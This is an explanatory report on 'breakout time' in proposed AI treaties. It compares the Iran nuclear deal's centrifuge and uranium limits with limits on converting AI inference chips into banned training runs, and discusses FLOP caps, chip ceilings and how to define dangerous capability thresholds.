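# Breakout time for converting AI inference fleets into prohibited training capacity

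## What does breakout time mean for AI chips?

Breakout time is how long a party to an arms agreement would need to reach the result the agreement forbids after deciding to break it openly. The party starts from the assets it has declared and may lawfully hold.

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy. For Iran, it meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep that time at about one year. Designers of AI agreements have since adopted the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs worldwide while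 still allowing people to use existing AI models. Such a treaty would leave many chips in working order, and those chips could also carry out the banned runs.

### One stock of chips, two uses

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that sets or changes those weights. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. AI developers do both on large fleets of specialised processors, and the two uses compete. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that computing power a lab spends on serving customers is not available for research, because both draw on the same chips.

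Training and inference can run on the same chips because both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Inference stops there, while training goes on to compare the output with the right answer and work backwards through the model, computing how much each weight contributed to the error so that it can adjust them all. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide, this backward pass takes two further matrix multiplications of the same size, or four more operations per weight. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, against two for inference. It also needs extra memory for intermediate results that inference can discard, but it uses no kind of arithmetic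 that an inference chip lacks. Some chips are sold specifically for inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is cautious about relying on them, because owners could likely repurpose some current chips of this kind for training without significant effort.

One arithmetic operation is one FLOP (a floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total count of FLOP. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes six times the product of those numbers, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The research group EleutherAI writes the same total a second way, as the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually completes per second, times the seconds the run lasts. Turned round, that gives the length of a run:

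time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × actual FLOP per second per chip)

The word "actual" matters because chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never reach the speed on the specification sheet.

Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. Scher and colleagues set it at 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number occupies sixteen binary digits. The research group Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* instead uses 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. An H100 counts as one unit under either definition, but a newer chip with unusually strong 8-bit performance counts for more under Epoch's, so Epoch's stock figures do not convert exactly into a treaty limit defined at 16-bit precision.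 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of all AI chips sold by about the start of 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that Broadcom shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 in the form of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google.

The unit leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. This is a real defect for inference, and Epoch AI published a separate index in November 2026 to correct it. The omission matters less for breakout because a violator would want to train quickly, and processing speed is most directly relevant to training, as Dean (2025) notes in *Compute Forecast*.

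A high rated speed is of little use for training, though, if the chips cannot work together. No single chip can hold a frontier model or process its training data in a useful time, so engineers spread both over thousands of chips. Each group of chips processes its own batch of text and computes how the weights should change. The groups then combine their changes before the next batch so that their copies of the model stay the same. In an ordinary large run, this happens every few seconds for weeks or months. The network links that carry the data between chips, servers and racks are called the interconnect.

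By a rough calculation, a model with a trillion weights produces about two terabytes of changes per training step at 16-bit precision. Moving them takes more than ten minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which Scher and colleagues treat separate machines as one cluster. Inference doesn't require this transfer, because one copy of a model fits in a server or a rack and copies serving different users don't need to exchange data. A fleet built only for inference may therefore have plenty of chips but too little interconnect, which is one of the few physical obstacles to using it for a banned training run.

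### What a ban on large runs leaves in place

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Samore (2022) explains in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* that the machines are identical and only their arrangement into connected groups differs. Iran's permitted programme therefore also gave it part of a bomb programme, and negotiators disagreed about how large that part was.

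Scher and colleagues see the same weakness in their own draft. They raise the concern that the existence of AI chips "makes breakout time too short", since a country that decided to flout the agreement might move quickly and leave others little time to act. If the world instead decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They keep the chips anyway so that people can still use existing models, and they trust strong verification and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time. Whether that trade is sensible depends on how short the breakout time would be.

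Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause progress in AI software while they continued to add chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the world's total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040, so if the deal then collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than if there had been no deal. Gan models a milder version, in which computing power doubles every six months during a pause. In that model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped if it starts cheating on the first day, but 5.74 months if it starts after two years of compliance. Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the exact months deserve little weight, but the direction is more certain because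 a bigger fleet finishes the same training run sooner.

### Open breakout and covert diversion

A party can break such an agreement in two ways. In an open breakout, it shuts inspectors out of its declared data centres and uses the chips for prohibited training, accepting that this will be detected. In covert diversion, it appears to comply while training in secret, either on hidden chips or on declared chips whose work it misreports. Nuclear specialists call the use of secret facilities "sneak-out", but they divide the categories slightly differently, since Samore's "breakout" includes attempts to delay detection at declared sites. He adds a third path, "creep-out", in which a country gradually expands its declared capacity while inspectors watch, and he thinks Iran did this after 2018.

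Breakout time measures only the open route, and safeguards that work well on one route can be nearly useless on the other. Monitoring workloads, for example, is a good defence against secret training on declared chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. But monitoring does little against a government that has just expelled the inspectors, because the expulsion has already given the warning that monitoring would provide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". To deal with overt violations, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project.

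Limits on chip numbers, by contrast, slow a party that uses its declared stock but do not constrain undeclared chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) criticised American strategy towards Iran on this ground. It argued that caps on centrifuges made sense against a crash programme at inspected sites, but that Iran would almost certainly build in secret, so negotiators should accept higher caps in return for transparency. American intelligence agencies also judged the secret route more likely, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

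That argument applies only partly to AI. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the reliable limit of satellite surveillance at about the same size. A smaller hidden site is far too slow for a run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so a violator in a hurry has good reason to use the declared fleet for the largest runs. But the Carnegie worry applies fully to smaller banned runs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first safeguard to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

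They are more confident about monitored sites, where they argue that the operator can, as a last resort, cut power to every chip from a single point. But in an open breakout, the operator is the violator or takes the violator's orders. Their analysis covers technical feasibility and sets aside questions of sovereignty, which is a reasonable way to limit a paper but excludes the case in which a government refuses to cooperate. Chips that stopped working without regular permission from abroad would still restrain a party after the inspectors had left. Gathering the chips at a few known sites would also help, and Scher and colleagues recommend this partly because other states could then disable the chips more easily.

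### A cap on runs and a ceiling on chips

Agreements can limit computing power in two easily confused units. A cap on each run limits the total FLOP it may use. A stock ceiling limits how many H100-equivalents a party may hold or keep in service, and so limits how many FLOP per second it can perform.

Only the ceiling on chips slows a breakout. The cap on training runs defines the offence and, while a party complies, keeps its models from advancing through scale alone. Once a government decides to exceed the cap, the cap no longer constrains it, but the government still lacks the chips that the ceiling kept it from owning. Lowering the cap does not slow a breakout either, because it brings the prohibited range closer to what the party is already doing and makes the smallest banned run quicker to finish.

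The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The cluster limit is meant to make an illegal run on unmonitored hardware impractically slow, and it does, since 16 H100s at full rated speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the limit does not apply inside monitored facilities, where most of the chips would be. There, 16,000 H100s at full rated speed would finish the same run in about 17 hours.

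At that speed the computation may no longer be the slow part. Breakout time for an inference fleet has two components:

breakout time = conversion time + computing time

Conversion time is how long the party takes to switch the fleet from inference to training by taking users off the chips, loading training software and data, changing the network where it is too slow, and testing that everything runs. Computing time is the length of the training run itself, from the formula above. A stock ceiling lengthens computing time. Halving the number of chips doubles it, while conversion takes about as long as before or even a little less. Limits on interconnect can lengthen both, because a party may have to rebuild its network first or else train more slowly on the existing one. The two periods can overlap if part of the fleet starts training early, in which case their sum somewhat overstates the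 breakout time.

It may be optimistic in another way. Samore notes that Iran could shorten its path to a weapon by building the non-nuclear parts in advance, though foreign governments might notice. A party planning an AI breakout could likewise write the code, collect the data and rehearse on small permitted runs before openly deciding to break out. Conversion time is measured from that open decision, so good preparation shortens it.

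Breakout time is long enough only if it exceeds the time other parties need to detect the violation and respond effectively. Heinonen treats nuclear breakout time the same way, as detection time plus action time. A month would be ample if others could switch off the chips in a day, but too short if they needed months of meetings to agree on what had happened.

### States and firms

The violator could be a state or a firm. The ban drafted by Scher and colleagues covers both, because each government promises not to conduct banned runs and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction conduct them. Firms matter because they have the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They also employ people who train large models, which should reduce conversion time.

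Unlike a state, a firm lacks the power to keep others out. A state can expel inspectors, defend its data centres and order several companies to pool their fleets. If a firm defied its own government, the government would probably cut off its electricity and arrest its managers long before a large training run finished. Open breakout by a firm is therefore plausible mainly where the government is slow, unwilling to act or complicit. A firm acting alone would do better to cheat secretly. Even then, some developers would depend on their cloud providers. OpenAI rents its computing power, in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it could not take over the fleet it uses unless those companies cooperated or failed to notice.

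## How did the Iran nuclear deal arrive at one year?

American negotiators worked backwards from a target of one year. Their instructions were to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Corey Hinderstein, a former US nuclear security official, in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* The agreement they reached in 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, does not explicitly require a one-year breakout time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) points out. It limits centrifuges and uranium, and the one-year figure is calculated from those limits.

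### The work in one bomb

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the minimum for one bomb. At 90% enrichment, that is about 28 kg of uranium. Henderson (2021) notes in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* that a design with more high explosive needs somewhat less. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says Iran, which has never built a bomb, would probably need at least the full amount because manufacturing wastes some.

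Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in centrifuges. One machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators connect many of them into cascades. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For a plant that turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted waste, the work is

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

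Here p, t and f are the shares of U-235 in the product, waste and feed. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so the formula measures how much sorting the plant has done.

Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute estimates that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. Henderson gives more detailed figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, which assume waste with 0.4% U-235. The first three rows below are those figures scaled up to 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The last row uses the same formula for 60% uranium, which Iran began producing years after the deal. The times are for a plant that performs 5,060 SWU a year.

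| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one bomb | Feed needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 170.4 | 4,730 | 8,000 kg | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 63.3 | 1,760 | 760 kg | 4 months |
| 19.75% | 17.7 | 490 | 130 kg | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 4.4 | 120 | 42 kg | 9 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning, when there is the most unwanted material to remove. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of U-235. Reaching 20% means removing about 965 of the others, and going from 20% to 90% means removing about 27 more. A country that holds 20% uranium has already done about 90% of the work, measured in SWU, and one that holds ordinary reactor fuel at 3.67% has done 63%.

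### Why 5,060 centrifuges gave about a year

Before the deal, most estimates of Iran's breakout time were two to three months. Iran had about 19,000 installed centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and several tons of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen calculated in 2015 that breakout with 9,000 working centrifuges would take six or seven months starting from natural uranium, but three months using Iran's low-enriched stock. Press reports at the time suggested that a deal would allow about 6,500 centrifuges. Breakout would then have taken nine months from natural uranium, but only seven or eight, by Heinonen's calculation, if Iran used an enriched stock cut to 500 kg.

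The final terms were tighter. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest and least efficient model. For 15 years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level.

The IR-1 had been performing at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would deliver between about 3,800 and 5,060. At 5,000 SWU per bomb, they would need 12 to 16 months starting from natural uranium alone. Iran could also use its permitted stock of 300 kg of hexafluoride, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium, about a quarter of the 760 kg needed for a bomb. Enriching this stock further would yield about 7 kg of weapons-grade material and save about 800 SWU. Iran would have to make the other 20 kg or so from natural uranium. The remaining 4,200 SWU would take 10 to 13 months, a range that includes the official estimate of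 one year. Breakages, wasted material and the need to reconfigure the cascades would all add time.

Hinderstein compares the variables to sliders, because negotiators can hold breakout time steady by moving one up and another down. Iran could keep thousands of centrifuges only because it gave up nearly all the uranium it had already enriched. If the deal had let Iran keep 760 kg of 3.67% uranium, enough for one bomb after further enrichment, only 1,760 SWU of work would have remained. A one-year breakout time would then have required a limit of about 1,760 IR-1s, at 1 SWU a year each. With a bomb's worth of 20% uranium in stock, the limit would have been about 490.

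The result also depends on how well each machine works, and the parties disagreed about that. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Heinonen and Simon Henderson reported that Washington assumed 0.9 to 1 SWU per IR-1, while Tehran used 0.66. They also calculated a figure of 1.3 from a public remark by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and thought that this rate would shorten the year to seven or eight months. One official's remark is weak evidence, and IAEA data showed the machines only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more. The United States also reportedly tested its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s. Still, the one-year figure was not very precise if changing one disputed input could reduce it to eight months.

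### The centrifuges in storage

The calculation counts only the 5,060 centrifuges that Iran could use for enrichment. The deal did not require Iran to destroy the others. Iran removed most of them and stored them at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under IAEA seals that would alert the agency to tampering. It also stored the piping, vacuum pumps and other cascade equipment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, this meant that Iran could not quickly reconnect the centrifuges and resume enrichment. Iran could take centrifuges out of storage to replace broken ones if inspectors watched.

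The protection this gave depended on how long it would take to reinstall the machines. The most important were 1,008 IR-2ms, a newer model that Iran had installed but never used for production. Each could do an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year, so together they could do 60 to 100% as much work as the whole permitted fleet. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) noted that the 12-month estimate left them out. The Institute, a think tank led by the former inspector David Albright, thought Iran would probably reinstall them in a breakout, which would cut the time to seven months.

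By the same rough calculation, the stored machines would have cut breakout time to five or six months if they had run from the first day. The Institute's seven-month estimate therefore allows about two to four months for reinstallation. That seems plausible, but nobody had to demonstrate it. The seals would have revealed the attempt at once but would not have slowed the work. Under an AI agreement that required surplus chips to be stored, breakout time would likewise depend on how quickly their owner could reconnect them.

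About 1,000 more IR-1s stayed at Fordow, an enrichment site inside a mountain, provided no uranium entered the site. Some of them were to make isotopes for medicine and industry. Heinonen and Henderson worried that Iran could quickly return these machines to enriching uranium. Heinonen's fact sheet had explained that this depended on the isotope. Centrifuges that had processed xenon would be fairly easy to convert back, but zinc or molybdenum would leave contamination that could hamper nuclear work. The choice of isotope could therefore affect how fast a later breakout would be.

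The one-year breakout time was also temporary. The Arms Control Association initially expected Iran's total enrichment capacity to stay constant through year 13. But in 2016 the Associated Press obtained the unpublished enrichment plan that Iran had submitted with the deal. It allowed Iran to take advanced machines out of storage from year 11 and raise capacity to about 12,500 SWU a year by the end of year 13. The Institute estimated that breakout time would be four months by then, and dividing the 4,200 SWU by the new capacity gives the same result.

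### What the year was meant to buy

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the year was meant to give other countries time to organise a response if Iran moved towards a bomb. The year therefore had to cover detection, agreement among governments that a violation had occurred, and then sanctions, negotiation or force.

Heinonen estimated how long the early steps would take. If Iran acted openly, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks at worst, and its board would need another one or two weeks to act. If Iran tried to hide the work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are traces of material collected at the sites. Results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and Iranian explanations would take at least another month. He thought this would leave only three or four months to act, which he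 called extremely short. Iran could also delay the process for many months by disputing the meaning of the text. On these estimates, a year would be ample time to respond to an open breakout and adequate for a concealed one, provided governments did not spend most of it arguing.

The IAEA's timeliness goals set how quickly it should detect missing material: one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The interval is longer for material that needs more work before it can go into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that turning weapons-grade uranium gas into metal may take only one to three weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. An annual check on low-enriched uranium would be far too slow for a country that could break out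 in three months, and barely adequate for one that needed a year. The deal instead gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment sites, and instruments measured enrichment levels in real time.

The one-year figure also helped politically. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Supporters called the 12 months an achievement, while critics complained that the breakout time would be "only" that long, and only for a decade. Heinonen's estimates support a breakout time of many months, but they do not support 12 over 10 or 15.

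### From twelve months to less than one week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal, and in July 2019 the IAEA began to confirm that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. By June 2020, Iran had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium and more than 6,100 working IR-1 centrifuges, along with several hundred advanced machines. The Arms Control Association reported that estimates of breakout time then ranged from three to six months. By the end of the year, the usual estimate was three to four months.

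Breakout time fell most steeply afterwards, when Iran enriched first to 20% and then to 60%. In March 2022, a State Department official put it at "as little as one week". A year later, General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US military officer, told Congress it was 10 to 15 days. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate in May 2025 was "probably less than one week". These short times were possible because, as the table shows, even the 5,060 SWU a year that the deal had allowed would turn 60% uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in nine days.

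Experts disagreed about whether inspectors would notice a breakout that fast in time. Albright's institute estimated in September 2023 that Iran could break out in 12 days with 40 kg of 60% uranium and three or four cascades. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reported the institute's warning that the IAEA might find this difficult to detect promptly. The Arms Control Association thought inspectors visited often enough to catch it. Either way, a 12-day breakout could begin and end within the one-month timeliness goal, and detection on the last day would have left no time for the international response that the one-year breakout time was supposed to allow.

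Returning to the deal would not have restored the full year. State Department officials said that breakout time under the old limits would now be shorter because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Iran would keep that experience even if it shipped out the uranium and dismantled the machines.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an assessment by Albright's institute reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that two independent experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, thought Iran could still build a weapon in a year, while Israel's atomic energy commission spoke of a setback of "many years". The Arms Control Association described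 a worst case in which Iran had already moved 60% enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges to a small hidden site, so that breakout would take only weeks.

A second US-Israeli campaign began in February 2026 and concentrated on conventional military targets. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported that the campaign had not changed American intelligence's estimate that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a nuclear weapon. Before the strikes of June 2025, the estimate was three to six months. The one-week estimates are not comparable because they cover only enriching the uranium.

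There is no reliable public figure for Iran's breakout time today, because calculating one requires the size of the uranium stock and the number of working centrifuges, and inspectors can currently confirm neither. In November 2026, the IAEA still listed 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It has been unable to verify that stock since the June 2025 bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), updated in October, calls the state of the programme unclear, although American and Iranian officials both say that enrichment has not resumed.

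### What the measure leaves out

Once Iran had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, and assemble it with explosives and a detonation system. Estimates of the time needed for this work range from several months to two years. When the negotiations ended in 2015, American intelligence estimated one year and assumed that Iran could do the work while it was enriching uranium. On that assumption, the first bomb would have taken about a year whether enrichment took two months or twelve, so the deal's longer breakout time did little to delay the bomb.

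Defenders can reply that uranium production is still the right step to time. Hinderstein calls it the "long pole in the tent", meaning the part of the project that delays the rest. The Arms Control Association, although critical of the measure, agrees that producing the material is probably the hardest step and that the later ones are easier to hide. Inspectors, and bombers if necessary, know where to find enrichment at declared sites, but once the uranium is finished, the few dozen kilograms could be anywhere. That is a good reason to measure the time needed to produce the uranium, as long as nobody mistakes it for the time needed to build a usable weapon.

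The one-year estimate also covers only the time needed to make enough material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran would be very unlikely to accept the consequences of breaking out for a single untested device, which might fail and would leave nothing in reserve. Under the deal's limits, this was a strong reason to think the real margin was longer than a year, because each further bomb would have taken about another year. The argument was much weaker by 2025, when Iran could have made enough material for one bomb in days and for as many as ten within weeks. Counting only to the first bomb is therefore cautious when a country has little enriched uranium, but it makes less difference when the country has a lot.

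Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. Between 2019 and early 2025, Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week, yet American intelligence agencies continued to judge that Iran was not building a weapon. Capacity and intent may then have moved in opposite directions after the strikes, which left the known enrichment plants in ruins. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reported that American agencies believed the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was more interested in a weapon than his father had been. A short breakout time is therefore poor evidence that a breakout is coming. It still made sense to limit capacity, because leaders can change their minds faster than engineers can install centrifuges. Inspectors can also count centrifuges, while a limit on intentions would have been hard to write down. The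 State Department official who praised the figure's political value also called it "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted from the talks.

The most serious omission is secret sites, since American agencies long considered them Iran's more likely route. Hinderstein answers that producing the material only at secret sites would take much longer than using everything Iran had. The deal was also meant to make such sites hard to supply by requiring monitoring of uranium mines for 25 years and centrifuge production for 20, so Iran would have had to duplicate its whole supply chain in secret. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, went further and argued that monitoring would almost certainly expose a breakout attempt even if breakout time fell below a year.

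These replies depended on inspections that Iran later restricted. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the IAEA has since been unable to account for all the machines. In June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. As a declared plant, it formally belongs in a breakout estimate, but nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges to count there.

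## What would an AI breakout count down to?

Estimates of Iran's breakout time all measured how long it would take to produce 25 kg of U-235, roughly enough for one bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent. Negotiators could count down to a training run of a certain size, which inspectors can measure, but size is an uncertain guide to danger. They could instead count down to a model with some dangerous ability, which is what they want to prevent, but nobody can reliably predict that ability.

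### A total number of operations

The most detailed FLOP limits come from a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

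The lower limit is 10^22 FLOP for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored sites, would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. Models trained with that much compute had also appeared harmless. Monitoring larger training runs would help inspectors learn how far training methods had improved despite the agreement's ban on research to improve them.

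Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so their ban at 10^24 is a guess. They set it slightly below the size of runs that produced near-frontier models in August 2025. They did not expect danger at that scale from the methods of the time, but they wanted a margin for better methods. Under their rules, any process that adjusts a model's weights counts as training, and low-precision operations count in full, so a developer could not reduce a run's counted size by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

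Many published models already exceed the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. Governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop anyone from improving those models much, which is the purpose of the post-training limit.

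This makes 10^24 FLOP an odd endpoint for a countdown. A government that openly trained a model from scratch with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would flagrantly breach the limit, but its model would probably be weaker than ones its citizens could already download. A low legal limit is sensible because it catches violators early. But a large data centre can reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day, so the breakout time would be little more than the time needed to convert the data centre. A useful countdown needs a larger total, enough to train a model more dangerous than the permitted ones. To choose that total, negotiators need some idea of which abilities a given amount of training produces.

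Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but they use FLOP because, before a model is trained, "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what it will be able to do.

### A dangerous ability

A proposal written ahead of the Trump–Xi summit planned for late September 2026 is modeled on the Iran deal and defines the end point by what a model can do. Regulators would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, and set the permitted level so that this would take at least two to three years. A model would count as dangerous if it were capable of fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors without human researchers, or if it could help attackers carry out biological attacks, such as creating and releasing new viruses.

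The proposal sets a three-year target to secure one year, which its author thinks slow human institutions need to react. The other two years are a margin for error. If the estimate of breakout time is three times too long, a three-year target still leaves one year, while a one-year target would leave four months.

The permitted level would change in response to events. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the overseers could order the destruction of the best permitted model and return to its predecessor. If a rogue group released a powerful model to the public, the overseers could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. A stricter limit on chips could also offset a looser limit on models, and vice versa, much as with centrifuges and uranium in the Iran negotiations. In the author's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 might give about the same breakout time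 as permitting only Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips.

By this standard, a freeze at the September 2026 frontier would have come too late. The author believed that full recursive self-improvement was then only one to two years away, and so suggested destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which is a very large demand to base on one person's estimate.

MIRI's drafts include a legal mechanism for tightening limits quickly. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a FLOP limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead lets a majority of a 15-member council extend the change if members cannot agree within 24 hours. The majority rule suits an adjustable limit better, because a government planning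 a breakout would want to veto a tighter one.

### Measuring the distance

For uranium, a formula converts the stock and the number of centrifuges into a date. The nearest thing for AI is a model with assumed inputs. Gan places AI progress on a scale F, from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress is

pace = constant × e^(ρF) × (research computing power)^ε

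Gan sets ρ so that research runs ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and sets ε to one half, so that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. With computing power also growing, getting from the bottom of the scale to the top takes 18 months, and the second half of the scale takes about three of those months.

The same equation gives the cut in chips needed to offset permitting a more capable model. With computing power held fixed, the time left from level F is proportional to e^(−ρF) − e^(−ρ), which is 0.9 at the bottom of the scale and 0.216 halfway up. Permitting a model at the halfway level therefore cuts the remaining time by a factor of 4.2. To restore that time by limiting chips, negotiators would have to cut the research fleet to about a seventeenth of its size. If ε were one instead of one half, a cut to about a quarter would be enough.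 Nobody has measured either parameter well enough to base a treaty on it, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) finds no clear "points of no return" that governments could watch for. Researchers do not know how to tell whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own, and they cannot readily translate benchmark scores into a level of risk. The evaluation group METR reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

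Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to apply even a numerical threshold. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic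 stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic and METR were cooperating and shared much of the same data, whereas rival governments would have less data and more reason to disagree.

The margin of two to three years is a partial answer, but a safety margin works best when people know roughly how wrong they might be. MIRI's FLOP limits also rest on a guess about danger, but they have an advantage once an agreement is signed, because two hostile governments can count operations and agree on whether a run exceeded the limit. So negotiators would do better to follow the Iran deal's approach, using estimates of ability to choose the limits and then writing the agreement itself in countable units, in this case FLOP and chips.

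### Permitted weights as partly enriched uranium

Iran could shorten its breakout time by starting with uranium it had already enriched. A violator of an AI agreement could do the same by continuing to train a permitted model from its saved weights.

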